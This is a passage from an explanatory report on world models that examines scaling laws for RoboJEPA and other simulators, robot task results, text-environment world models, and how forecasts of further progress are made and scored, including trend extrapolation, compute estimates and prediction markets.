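$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{\,\alpha - \gamma \ln C}$$

The other two laws came from earlier work on scaling. The "broken" law allows the slope to change around a certain level of compute, and the "unified" law treats model size and data separately.

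| Curve | Average miss on DROID | Average miss on RoboCasa |
|---|---|---|
| Plain power law | 0.0020 | 0.0037 |
| Second-order power law | 0.0006 | 0.0014 |
| Broken law | 0.0010 | 0.0018 |
| Unified law | 0.0014 | 0.0057 |

The second-order law was the most accurate on both datasets. But even the plain power law missed by only about 1% of the total error on DROID, so any of the four laws would have given useful predictions for these two models.

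### The choice of curve changes the forecast

The curves disagree much more about models that nobody has trained. The plain power law for DROID has $E = 0.182$, $A = 108.8$ and an exponent of −0.151. At $10^{22}$ operations it gives

$$0.182 + 108.8 \times (10^{22})^{-0.151} = 0.182 + 0.052 = 0.234$$

The second-order law has $E = 0.218$, $A = 7.96 \times 10^{-19}$, $\alpha = 1.91$ and $\gamma = 0.02308$. The natural logarithm of $10^{22}$ is 50.66, so the exponent is $1.91 - 0.02308 \times 50.66 = 0.741$, and the curve gives

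$$0.218 + 7.96 \times 10^{-19} \times (10^{22})^{0.741} = 0.218 + 0.016 = 0.234$$

A positive exponent looks wrong for an error that falls with compute. But the exponent itself gets smaller as compute grows, fast enough for the whole term to shrink. Repeating the calculation at other levels of compute gives these errors:

| Operations | Plain power law | Second-order power law |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{20}$ | 0.286 | 0.288 |
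| $10^{21}$ | 0.255 | 0.256 |
| $10^{22}$ | 0.234 | 0.234 |
| $10^{23}$ | 0.219 | 0.223 |
| $10^{24}$ | 0.208 | 0.219 |
| No limit | 0.182 | 0.218 |

Up to $10^{22}$ operations, the two curves are almost identical. At $10^{24}$, about ten times the compute of the largest run, they differ enough to lead to different decisions. Going from $10^{22}$ to $10^{24}$ would reduce the error by 11% on the plain curve and by 6% on the second-order one. The plain curve's 0.208 is below the second-order curve's floor, so if the second-order curve is right, no amount of compute would reach it with this data and training method. On RoboCasa the floors are even further apart, at 0.075 and 0.171.

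Zholus and colleagues conclude that RoboJEPA is close to saturation. Under the second-order law, the largest run has an error of about 0.223 on DROID, which is only 0.005 above the law's floor, compared with 0.037 under the plain law. The broken law, which made the next-best forecasts, gives the conclusion some support because its floors are nearly the same as those of the second-order law.

The evidence for the floor is much weaker than the evidence for the short-range forecasts. Zholus and colleagues chose the second-order law because it did best on the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, so those models aren't an independent test of it. The test also extrapolated only a short distance, since a training step for the largest model takes less than four times as much compute as one for the 2-billion-parameter model. The formula has no meaning outside the range of the data. For example,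 below about $10^{18}$ operations, the fitted curve for DROID shows the error rising with compute.

Zholus and colleagues attribute the near-saturation to repeated training on a fixed set of recordings, and expect further progress to require more, and more varied, robot data. However, an appendix describes the same runs as passing through the data only once, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation. They also kept the encoder fixed, so the near-saturation may also be partly due to information its embeddings leave out.

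Zholus and colleagues found that scaling depended heavily on the encoder. With the older V-JEPA 2, the predictor often collapsed beyond a certain size, and adding data sometimes made training unstable. With V-JEPA 2.1, performance improved predictably with model size. The newer encoder is much better at tasks such as estimating depth, but it has a lower published score on the physics test IntPhys 2 (58.8% against 66.0%). Zholus and colleagues suspect that detailed information about each part of the image matters more for scaling than the knowledge IntPhys 2 tests. They didn't test this difference in isolation, and the encoders also differ in size.

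### Lower error and harder tasks

To see whether a lower error helps a robot, Zholus and colleagues used the models to plan movements in simulated kitchens from a goal picture. They found that different abilities appeared at different levels of compute:

| Task | Training compute |
|---|---|
| Move the gripper to a position | Appears near $10^{20}$ operations |
| Do so while holding an object | Appears near $3 \times 10^{20}$ |
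| Reach around an obstacle | Improves from about $10^{21}$, levels off near $10^{22}$ |
| Push an object towards a target | Appears near $10^{22}$ |

Performance on the easy tasks improved smoothly with compute and soon levelled off. Performance on reaching around an obstacle, such as a coffee machine, did not at first improve steadily with scale. The gripper has to move away from its goal before it can approach it, so the planner must look several steps ahead. Smaller models often did better than larger ones, and the model with 300 million parameters beat the one with 1 billion, even though the prediction error of these same models had followed a smooth curve.

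Zholus and colleagues first trained the models on rollouts of only two steps, then repeated the last phase of training with ten-step rollouts and some higher-resolution images. After that, performance on the obstacle task rose clearly with compute. Models with fewer than 300 million parameters still mostly left the gripper stuck on the wrong side.

The new training also lowered the fitted floor for prediction error, without any new recordings. So the "irreducible" error depends on the training method, encoder and data. The longer rollouts took three to four times as much compute per step for most model sizes, but they gave a lower error for the same total compute once that total passed a threshold somewhere between $5 \times 10^{20}$ and $10^{21}$ operations. Zholus and colleagues changed rollout length and image resolution together, so it isn't clear how much each contributed.

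In the pushing test, a trial counted as a success if the object moved towards its target, even if it didn't arrive. No model managed this below about $10^{22}$ operations. A smooth curve for prediction error would not have shown where that threshold lay, so a developer who needs a robot to push things has to test pushing. Zholus and colleagues similarly advise building a test for the ability you want first, then estimating how much compute that ability takes.

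A model with lower prediction error can also perform worse. In the Rubik's Cube experiment, Guo and colleagues found that after 1.5 million training videos, the model with 1 billion parameters had a lower error than the one with 70 million, but it drew all the visible stickers correctly in only 3.7% of frames, compared with 41% for the smaller model. They measured the error with real earlier frames as input, while in the accuracy test each model built on its own frames. RoboJEPA's error is measured on rollouts, which may be why it is a better guide to performance.

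Guo and colleagues also tried to estimate how much compute a model would need to get 98% of frames right. They fitted one curve to the middle third of their best results and another to the last third. Both curves gave estimates far above the compute they had used, but the two estimates differed so much that the team treats them only as illustrations.

### Success on a real robot

Zholus and colleagues tested the most heavily trained model of each size on a real robot arm. The robot received one picture of the finished task, without the pictures of intermediate stages that V-JEPA 2-AC had needed. These are the success rates:

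| Parameters | Grasp | Lift an object | Pick and place | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 million | 30% | 2% | 17% | 16% |
| 50 million | 30% | 8% | 13% | 17% |
| 100 million | 27% | 20% | 10% | 19% |
| 300 million | 37% | 18% | 17% | 24% |
| 1 billion | 50% | 24% | 10% | 28% |
| 2 billion | 43% | 40% | 31% | 38% |
| 4 billion | 60% | 30% | 21% | 37% |
| 8 billion | 67% | 50% | 27% | 48% |

The average rises fairly steadily, from 16% to 48%, as the model becomes about 360 times larger. Most of the improvement is in grasping and lifting. In pick and place, the 2-billion-parameter model does best, and performance shows no upward trend across the three largest models.

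Small models often approached the object well but then accidentally opened the gripper and dropped it. Only models with at least 2 billion parameters reliably kept the gripper closed, and the larger ones could recover from a bad first grasp.

Two robot policies that follow written instructions had a different pattern of results. $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded in 53% of pick-and-place trials, about twice the rate of the largest RoboJEPA model, but in only 5% of grasping trials and no lifting trials. The comparison is loose because the policies received text instead of a goal picture and had extra training on DROID, where instructions to "lift" are rare. The largest RoboJEPA model is not yet a dependable robot controller, even though its prediction error may be close to the lowest it can reach.

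### How much does more data help?

RoboJEPA's curves show how results change as compute grows on a fixed set of recordings. Dyna Robotics (2026) reports the effect of adding data. It trained its robot model, Dyna-2, on up to one million hours of first-person human video. In its press release, the company announces a scaling law in which robot performance improves with every added hour "without hitting plateaus". The company is promoting its main product, so the claim needs more support than a press release.

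topicqueue, in *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*, gives more detail. Dyna Robotics trained the same model on four amounts of video, then trained each version on robot data and tested it on 14 tasks:

| Hours of human video | Overall task score |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20% |
| 10,000 | 28% |
| 100,000 | 45% |
| 1,000,000 | 53% |

Every tenfold increase helped, but four data points are too few to tell whether the gains are slowing. The second-to-last increase added 17 percentage points and the last added 8. Success on one task, turning a key in a lockbox, rose from 0% at 100,000 hours to 90% at a million. If that task is one of the 14 and all count equally, it accounts for more than 6 of the last 8 points.

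The website gmagazine gives the model's error on human video kept out of training as $0.0691 \times D^{-0.018}$, where $D$ is the amount of data. I haven't found this formula in a primary source.

The formula comes from a secondary report, so it may be inaccurate. If it is right, ten times the data reduces the error by only 4%, and a thousand times the data reduces it by 12%. The task score more than doubled over the same range, so a small drop in average error can accompany a large improvement in what a robot can do.

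According to gmagazine, Dyna-2 doesn't generate video when it controls a robot. It learns by predicting video but then works as a policy, so its results provide little evidence about how a simulator's quality would improve with more data.

Besnier and colleagues found that their driving-video model needed surprisingly little distinct footage. They trained a 135-million-parameter model several times on the same number of clips, drawn from smaller and smaller collections. Cutting the collection from 5,500 hours to 55 raised the error only from 0.0939 to 0.0980. With 5.5 hours, when training repeated each clip about 2,000 times, the error rose sharply. They expect larger models trained for longer to need more footage.

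This test measures average error, which rare events hardly affect, so 55 hours would not necessarily be enough for a safety simulator.

More data can also improve predictions without improving decisions. Garrido and colleagues found that larger latent action models, longer training and more video all improved predictions. For robot planning, longer training clearly helped, larger models helped mainly with one of the two types of latent action, and more video made no clear difference. The researchers suggest that the planning tests used movements too simple to reveal the improvement.

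### Worlds made of text

In text environments, it is easier to see why some need more data than others. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained language models to act as world models for five text environments. The model reads what has happened so far and the agent's next action, then writes the environment's response. For example, when the agent opens a drawer in a household environment, the model might have to list what is inside.

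The researchers varied the number of training examples, most of which were complete attempts at a task by GPT-4o. To measure how well rollouts carried over to the real environment, they had an agent choose its actions inside the world model, then replayed those actions in the real environment. They divided the success rate of the replayed actions by the agent's success rate when it worked in the real environment from the start.

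| Environment | Examples before accuracy levels off | Correct next responses | Success carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | About 20,000 | 99.9% | 96% |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | About 20,000 | 98.6% | 91% |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | About 20,000 | 70.6% | 92% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | About 70,000 | 79.1% | 67% |
| StableToolBench (use of software tools) | Still improving at 160,000 | 48.9% | Not tested |

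The accuracy figures are for a model with 7 billion parameters. In the three environments with fixed rules, a model with 1.5 billion was nearly as accurate, while in the other two, accuracy kept improving with model size. The TextWorld figure is an underestimate because a situation can have several correct descriptions and the test accepted only one.

WebShop is hard because the model has to generate product search results, and no rule determines what a shop has in stock. When Li and colleagues started the rollouts with real search results, the share of GPT-4o's success that carried over rose from 56% to nearly 100%. Scaling alone could not have produced this gain, because even a larger model cannot infer a shop's stock from search terms.

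The variety of the data mattered as well as the amount. In SciWorld, Li and colleagues compared 4,000 examples from GPT-4o with 1,000 from each of four agents. For GPT-4o-mini, a weaker agent that contributed to neither set, the share of success that carried over rose from 49% to 81% with the mixed data. Weak agents make mistakes that rarely appear in a strong agent's data. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, however, the share fell from 87% to 75%.

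## How is the trend used to forecast further gains, and how well does that work?

A scaling law predicts a model's error, but most public forecasts about world models are about other things, such as when a generated world will last an hour or when a million people will pay to play in one. Forecasters make these predictions from past progress in three main ways. A *milestone forecast* orders past systems by difficulty and predicts the next one in the series. A *trend forecast* measures one quantity over time and extends the curve. A *compute forecast* combines a scaling law with an estimate of how much compute developers will use.

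### Milestones: from one room to a city street

In 2018 a policy learned to dodge fireballs inside a model of a single room. In 2024 Genie generated platform games from pictures, in 2025 Genie 3 generated 3D worlds in real time, and in 2026 Waymo adapted Genie 3 to simulate streets. One forecast based on these milestones is that a simulator good enough to train general-purpose robots is only a step or two away.

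Developers often describe world models as a step towards artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Decoder quotes a Genie 2 researcher who said the team had always imagined a model that would "generate an endless curriculum for training embodied AGI", meaning AGI that acts through a body, and that Genie 2 was a big step towards such a model. Parker-Holder and Fruchter called world models "a key stepping stone on the path to AGI" when they announced Genie 3. The newsletter *This Week in Robotic Learning (TWIRL) #5* quotes a more cautious claim from one of the best-funded laboratories, that learned simulators combined with learned rewards "may provide a path to generating AI agents with superhuman adaptability".

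These arguments depend on the remaining steps being about as large as the earlier ones and on the same methods working for them. The record only partly supports this. Ha and Schmidhuber trained their *Doom* policy inside the model and measured how well it did in the real game. Genie 3's worlds are far richer visually, but its developers didn't test whether skills an agent learned in them transferred elsewhere, so the evidence for transfer is weaker than in the earlier work. Better evidence comes from narrower models such as Ctrl-World, whose rollouts helped a real robot arm.

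*This Week in Robotic Learning (TWIRL) #5* reports that hand-written simulators are still the most widely used in robotics in 2026, because learned ones "just aren't good enough to actually be useful", and that specialized models have found more uses than general ones. But it adds that an outsider looking at OpenAI in 2019 would have seen no useful product either.

Yann LeCun's more basic objection is that predicting pixels is the wrong route to machine intelligence, so better generated video wouldn't bring it closer. According to the newsletter, he thinks AGI is decades or at least many years away. Neither he nor Google specifies a test and a date, so nobody can score their views.

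A milestone argument is easier to check when the forecaster names the missing part. In 2024 a commenter on the prediction site Manifold pointed to distribution matching distillation, a new method that let an image generator make 20 images per second. The commenter thought it would probably work for video too, after which "you just have to add controls". Before the end of the year, Yin and colleagues had used the method to build the fast video model CausVid.

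Even a good list of milestones may leave out the next important one. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, reproduces a 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do. The table leaves out answering questions, generating images and programming, which were among AI's best-known abilities nine years later.

### How fast does consistency duration double?

A trend forecast needs one quantity, measured in the same way on several dates, and it assumes that the growth rate will stay the same. If a quantity grows from $x_1$ to $x_2$ in a time $\Delta t$, its doubling time is

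$$T_{\text{double}} = \Delta t \times \frac{\ln 2}{\ln (x_2 / x_1)}$$

Consistency duration looks like a good candidate, because there is some figure for every Genie model since the second. Genie 3 came 8 months after Genie 2, and Genie 4 came 14.7 months after Genie 3. The result depends heavily on which figures go into the formula:

| Models | Change in duration | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Genie 2 to Genie 3 | 10 seconds to 1 minute | 3.1 months |
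| Genie 2 to Genie 3 | 20 seconds to 1 minute | 5.0 months |
| Genie 2 to Genie 3 | 1 minute to 1 minute | No growth |
| Genie 3 to Genie 4 | 1 minute to 2 minutes | 14.7 months |
| Genie 3 to Genie 4 | "A few minutes" to 2 minutes | No growth |

Extending the trend in the first two rows from one minute in August 2025 would have given a forecast of 7.5 to 27 minutes for Genie 4's release date, but the press reported two minutes.

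These figures don't prove that progress slowed down, because they mix how long a world stays consistent, how far back the model's memory reaches, and how long Google lets people play. *DeepMind reveals Genie 3 “world model” that creates real-time interactive simulations* puts Genie 2's memory at about 10 seconds in most simulations.

Only the two visual memory lengths, 10 seconds and one minute, are therefore comparable. They give a doubling time of 3.1 months, but an exponential curve fits any two points exactly. A third point would test whether the growth is exponential, but Google hasn't published the length of Genie 4's visual memory.

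The uncertainty grows as the forecast extends further ahead. Lengthening a Genie world from two minutes to an hour takes 4.9 doublings, which would happen in early 2028 with a doubling time of 3.1 months, or in late 2032 with one of 14.7 months.

Software tasks have a better-defined trend. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures a *time horizon*, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes with 50% success. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, 2026) estimates that the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months and has reached up to 27 hours for public models. METR's long-run estimate in 2025 was a doubling every seven months. A month of full-time work, about 167 hours, is 2.6 doublings above 27 hours. Models would reach it by September 2027 at the faster rate and by mid-2028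 at the slower one, a gap of less than a year, compared with almost five years for Genie.

METR's forecast could still be wrong, because the 27-hour figure comes from newer and harder tasks than the earlier figures and the growth rate has already changed once. But its measure has a clear threshold, which is that the model succeeds half the time. A company that reports "up to two minutes" doesn't say how many worlds it tried, and the longest result tends to increase with more attempts even if the model stays the same.

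### What would a thousand times the compute do?

A compute forecast assumes that the fitted curve will hold for models larger than any trained so far. It also assumes that developers will spend the extra compute on the kind of model being forecast, and that they will have enough suitable data. Finally, it assumes that lower error will give the model the abilities people want.

Erdil estimates that the total compute used for AI will grow about a thousandfold by the end of the decade. If the largest RoboJEPA run grew as much, which is a generous assumption for a robot model, the plain power law would predict an 11% reduction in its error on DROID. The second-order law, which made better predictions for the largest models, predicts a reduction of only 2%. Neither figure shows which new tasks the robot could do, since RoboJEPA couldn't push objects towards a target until it reached about $10^{22}$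 operations.

Erdil thinks that extending a trend is often more reliable for tasks that AI can already do at a basic level. For tasks it can't do at all, he prefers to reason from the resources the task requires, using the human brain as proof that a solution exists. World models involve both kinds of task. Their frame rates and picture quality have been rising for years, so a short extrapolation is reasonable. But when Ma and colleagues tested whether a bath keeps filling while the camera is turned away, every model with camera controls scored 0%. Extrapolating from scores of zero gives a forecast of zero for every future year, even if models will gain the ability within a year.

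Erdil's own method produces very rough numbers. By his estimate, a person's brain performs about $10^{24}$ operations by the age of 30. The largest AI training runs had already passed this, but AI lacks an equally good learning algorithm. He assumes that finding one will take between $10^{30}$ operations, an upper limit on the compute spent so far, and $10^{45}$, an upper limit on what evolution could have used. He treats each factor of ten in that range as equally likely. A thousandfold increase in compute covers three of the 15 factors, or 20%, which he halves to allow for errors in his assumptions. This gives a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030, which he considers an underestimate. If the upper limit were $10^{40}$, the same calculation would give 15%, and no experiment could determine which limit is right.

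### Bets on games with AI-rendered graphics

On Manifold, people bet on questions, mostly with play money, and the price of a bet serves as a probability. In 2024, CDBiddulph, in *Will a video game with AI-rendered graphics get 1 million downloads*, set unusually detailed terms:

- An AI must render the graphics at least half of the time in an average playthrough.
- It must generate at least one image per second.
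- The images must generally depend on the player's very recent actions.
- A game doesn't count if the AI only improves the picture from a conventional 3D engine or fills in frames.

About a week later, DeepMind published the first Genie. Because it ran at exactly one frame per second, CDBiddulph judged that it already met all the terms except the million downloads.

In September 2024, traders gave a 25% chance that a game would reach a million downloads by 2026, 54% by 2030 and 79% by 2038. That autumn, the company Decart released Oasis, a free AI-generated imitation of *Minecraft* playable in a browser. CDBiddulph later wrote that an earlier version of the question had resolved because Oasis had a million users. If CDBiddulph meant the download questions, an event that traders gave a 25% chance of happening within about a year happened within about two months.

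Not everyone accepted Oasis as an example. One commenter objected, "That's a toy, not a video game", and pointed out that nobody had paid for it. CDBiddulph had already written a stricter question, Manifold's *When will AI-rendered video games have 1 million paid users?*, which counts everyone who has ever paid for such a game. These were the prices in June 2025:

| By the end of | Probability | Implied chance in that year, if it hasn't happened before |
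|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 24% | 24% (about six months) |
| 2026 | 34% | 13% |
| 2027 | 41% | 11% |
| 2028 | 43% | 3% |
| 2029 | 48% | 9% |
| 2030 | 53% | 10% |

The last column is calculated from the prices. For 2026, it is (34 − 24) / (100 − 24), or 13%. The traders apparently thought, for no obvious reason, that a million paying users were almost twice as likely to appear in the second half of 2025 as in the whole of 2026. Only 22 people had traded on the question, so the prices probably reflect a few individual bets more than a considered forecast. None of the simulators described earlier was on general sale in 2025, so the answer for that year is almost certainly no. If 2025 is ruled out, the June prices imply a 38% chance by 2030 instead of 53%.

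The outcome at the next deadlines may depend on what counts as paying for a game. In the comments, a trader asked what would happen if OpenAI included an AI-rendered game in its ordinary subscription. CDBiddulph decided that it would count if a million subscribers tried it. Google has since done something similar by including Genie in a subscription with cloud storage and a coding tool. A judge would still have to decide whether a two-minute world without rules or a goal is a video game.

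The question could also resolve "no" because of the rule against conventional 3D engines, even if AI games become popular. Slashdot's *Google's Genie 4 World Model Adds Audio, More Realistic Worlds* (2026) quotes Google research director Tejas Kulkarni, who predicts "hybrid world models" in which Gemini writes code and text and Genie turns them into a simulation. Zing-1.0 already gives its video model a plain picture from a game engine. Even if a million people paid for a game like that, the question could still resolve "no", which most readers would not expect.

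The traders also argued about whether anyone needs generated graphics. One asked why an AI shouldn't create 3D objects as needed and let an ordinary engine draw them. CDBiddulph replied that if a player fires a rocket at a building, such a system immediately needs new objects for the ruin and every piece of debris, while a video model can draw them as easily as any other view. An engine also limits the game to what its code allows. Since then, language models have become much better at writing that code. Axios' *The video game industry's new cheat code* (2026) describes playable shooters that people made this way. It quotes the investor Matt Shumer, who predicts that anything "kind of possible" now is "going to be nailed" in a year.

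Other markets on AI and games provide even less evidence about world models:

- In June 2026, Accrue listed two Manifold questions about what AI will be able to generate by 2029. Traders gave 71% for games comparable to independent titles of about 2023, and 35% for mid-market titles. Games written as code would count.
- Manifold's *By 2030, will a videogame that uses generative AI to create content* asks whether such a game will be among the ten most played on the Steam store. The price was 82% in May 2026. The game must use AI "in what I consider to be a substantial way", so traders also have to predict the author's opinion. AI-written dialogue could be enough.
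- Solflare's *Will xAI release a video game before 2027?* stood at 25% in June 2026, and its deadline is a few weeks away. It defines a game so broadly that a simple browser game would count.

### How good have AI forecasts been?

Forecasts about other kinds of AI have a longer record. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts from a survey with the best scores at the end of that year. Forecasters predicted 40% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the best score was 40.7%. They predicted 62% on the security test Cybench, and the best score was 82%. They predicted 60% on OSWorld, which tests simple computer tasks. Epoch AI first recorded a best score of 66.3%, then corrected it to 72.6%, which doubled the forecasters' error.

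Over a longer period, the record looks worse. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on other topics, were among the furthest off. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but Todd counted $100 billion by July. AI experts were closer but still underestimated the pace, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

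The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found no overall difference in accuracy between superforecasters and subject experts on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. This result is compatible with Todd's because the questions also covered climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and the participants made their forecasts in 2022.

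Past underestimates of AI progress do not justify raising every forecast about world models, because most of them concern language models, which can improve by practising on tasks whose answers a program can check. Extending the early Genie trend would have produced an overestimate, by a factor of more than three if the press figure for Genie 4 is right.

### What could slow progress down?

Longer memory requires more computation. Parker-Holder and Fruchter explain that when a user returns to a place after a minute, Genie 3 has to find the relevant information from a minute ago, several times per second. If a model compared each new frame with all the earlier ones, the last frame of an hour would take 60 times as many comparisons as the last frame of a minute, and the whole hour about 3,600 times as many as the whole minute. Retrieval and compression avoid most of this computation, but they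 can lose the detail that the user comes back to see.

The cost per user limits how long people can play, even if the model could continue. Google says it limits Project Genie sessions to 60 seconds so that more people can try the app, since each session uses a dedicated chip, according to Particle.news' *Google Launches Project Genie, an Experimental Tool for AI-Built Interactive Worlds*. One chip can serve at most 1,440 one-minute sessions per day, or 24 one-hour sessions. At launch, access required a $250-a-month plan, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google introduces Project Genie virtual world generator* (2026). Some open models, including Matrix-Game 4.0 and ABot-World-0, now run on hardware the player already owns, as ordinary games do, so this limit could ease quickly for people who accept simpler worlds.

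Recordings of actions are scarce, especially for robots. RoboJEPA's recordings amount to less than 1% of the internet video on which Meta trained V-JEPA 2. *TWIRL #5* points out that this scarcity is also robot companies' main reason to want general world models. If they collected enough real data before the simulators became good, they would need the simulators less. Developers of general simulators are therefore betting that robot data will stay scarce for years.

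### What could speed it up?

Unlabelled video makes the shortage of action data less serious. Dreamer 4 needed action labels for only 100 of its 2,541 hours of *Minecraft*, and Dianjing learned to follow robot commands from about 65 hours of recordings. Rare events are harder to learn this way, because a few dozen hours of successful grasps can teach a model how the arm moves but contain few examples of a cup slipping.

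Users may supply some of the missing actions. Bellan (2026), in *I built marshmallow castles in Google’s new AI world generator*, describes the release of Project Genie as part of an effort to collect feedback and training data. A log of a Genie session pairs real key presses with generated pictures, so it shows what people try to do and where they get annoyed, but not what would have happened in a real place.

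More compute should help with speed and picture quality. Large video generators will also keep improving for reasons unrelated to simulation, and each improved generator is a better starting point for a world model, as MiniMax H3 was for Dianjing.

AI systems may also speed up the research. METR reports that models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimization tasks. Making a generator fast enough for live use involves much of the same work, so this help should first bring lower costs and higher frame rates. It doesn't speed up the recording of robot data, which happens in real time.

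Cheaper and faster simulators are a fairly safe prediction for the next year or two. There is much less basis for predicting when a simulator will be able to retain an hour of changes to its world, because this gets harder as sessions get longer and nobody has measured progress on it consistently.

### How to write a forecast question that can be scored

The following steps turn "When will generated worlds last longer?" into a question with a definite answer.

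1. **Choose one quantity.** A good choice is the time by which half of a set of test worlds have failed. Unlike "up to two minutes", this doesn't improve when a developer tries more worlds and shows the best one.

2. **Fix the test.** For example, use 100 starting images, which the testers keep private until the test. In each world the player changes one thing, such as opening a door, walks away, and comes back every 30 seconds. Use the same route for every model, measured by the distance covered, because a key press moves the camera further in some models than in others.

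3. **Define failure.** A world fails at the first return when at least two of three judges, who don't know which model they are watching, agree that the door or its surroundings have changed without a cause.

4. **Say which systems count.** The question should specify whether a game engine may store the state, whether a model that is available only in a subscription bundle qualifies, and whether the developer may write extra descriptions for each world. The Manifold questions show how much can depend on such details.

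5. **Test a current model first.** Forecasters need a starting value, and a trial run will reveal unclear rules. With 100 worlds, a measured success rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so a model that goes from 50 to 55 may not have improved.

6. **Give an exact deadline and say who will run the test.** "By 2028" could mean the first or the last day of the year. If nobody runs the test, the question should be void, because "no" would reward people who predicted failure when all that failed was the funding.

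7. **Ask for several probabilities and score them.** The finished question might be: "On 31 December 2027, will any model open to the public keep at least 50 of the 100 worlds intact for ten minutes?" Forecasters can give separate answers for two, ten and 60 minutes. A common measure of their error is the Brier score, $(p - o)^2$, where $p$ is the forecast probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and a constant forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. If Oasis did settle the download questions, the 25% forecast for 2026 scores 0.56 and the 54% forecast for 2030 scores 0.21. Both scores come from the same event, so they count as roughly one test of the forecasters' judgement.
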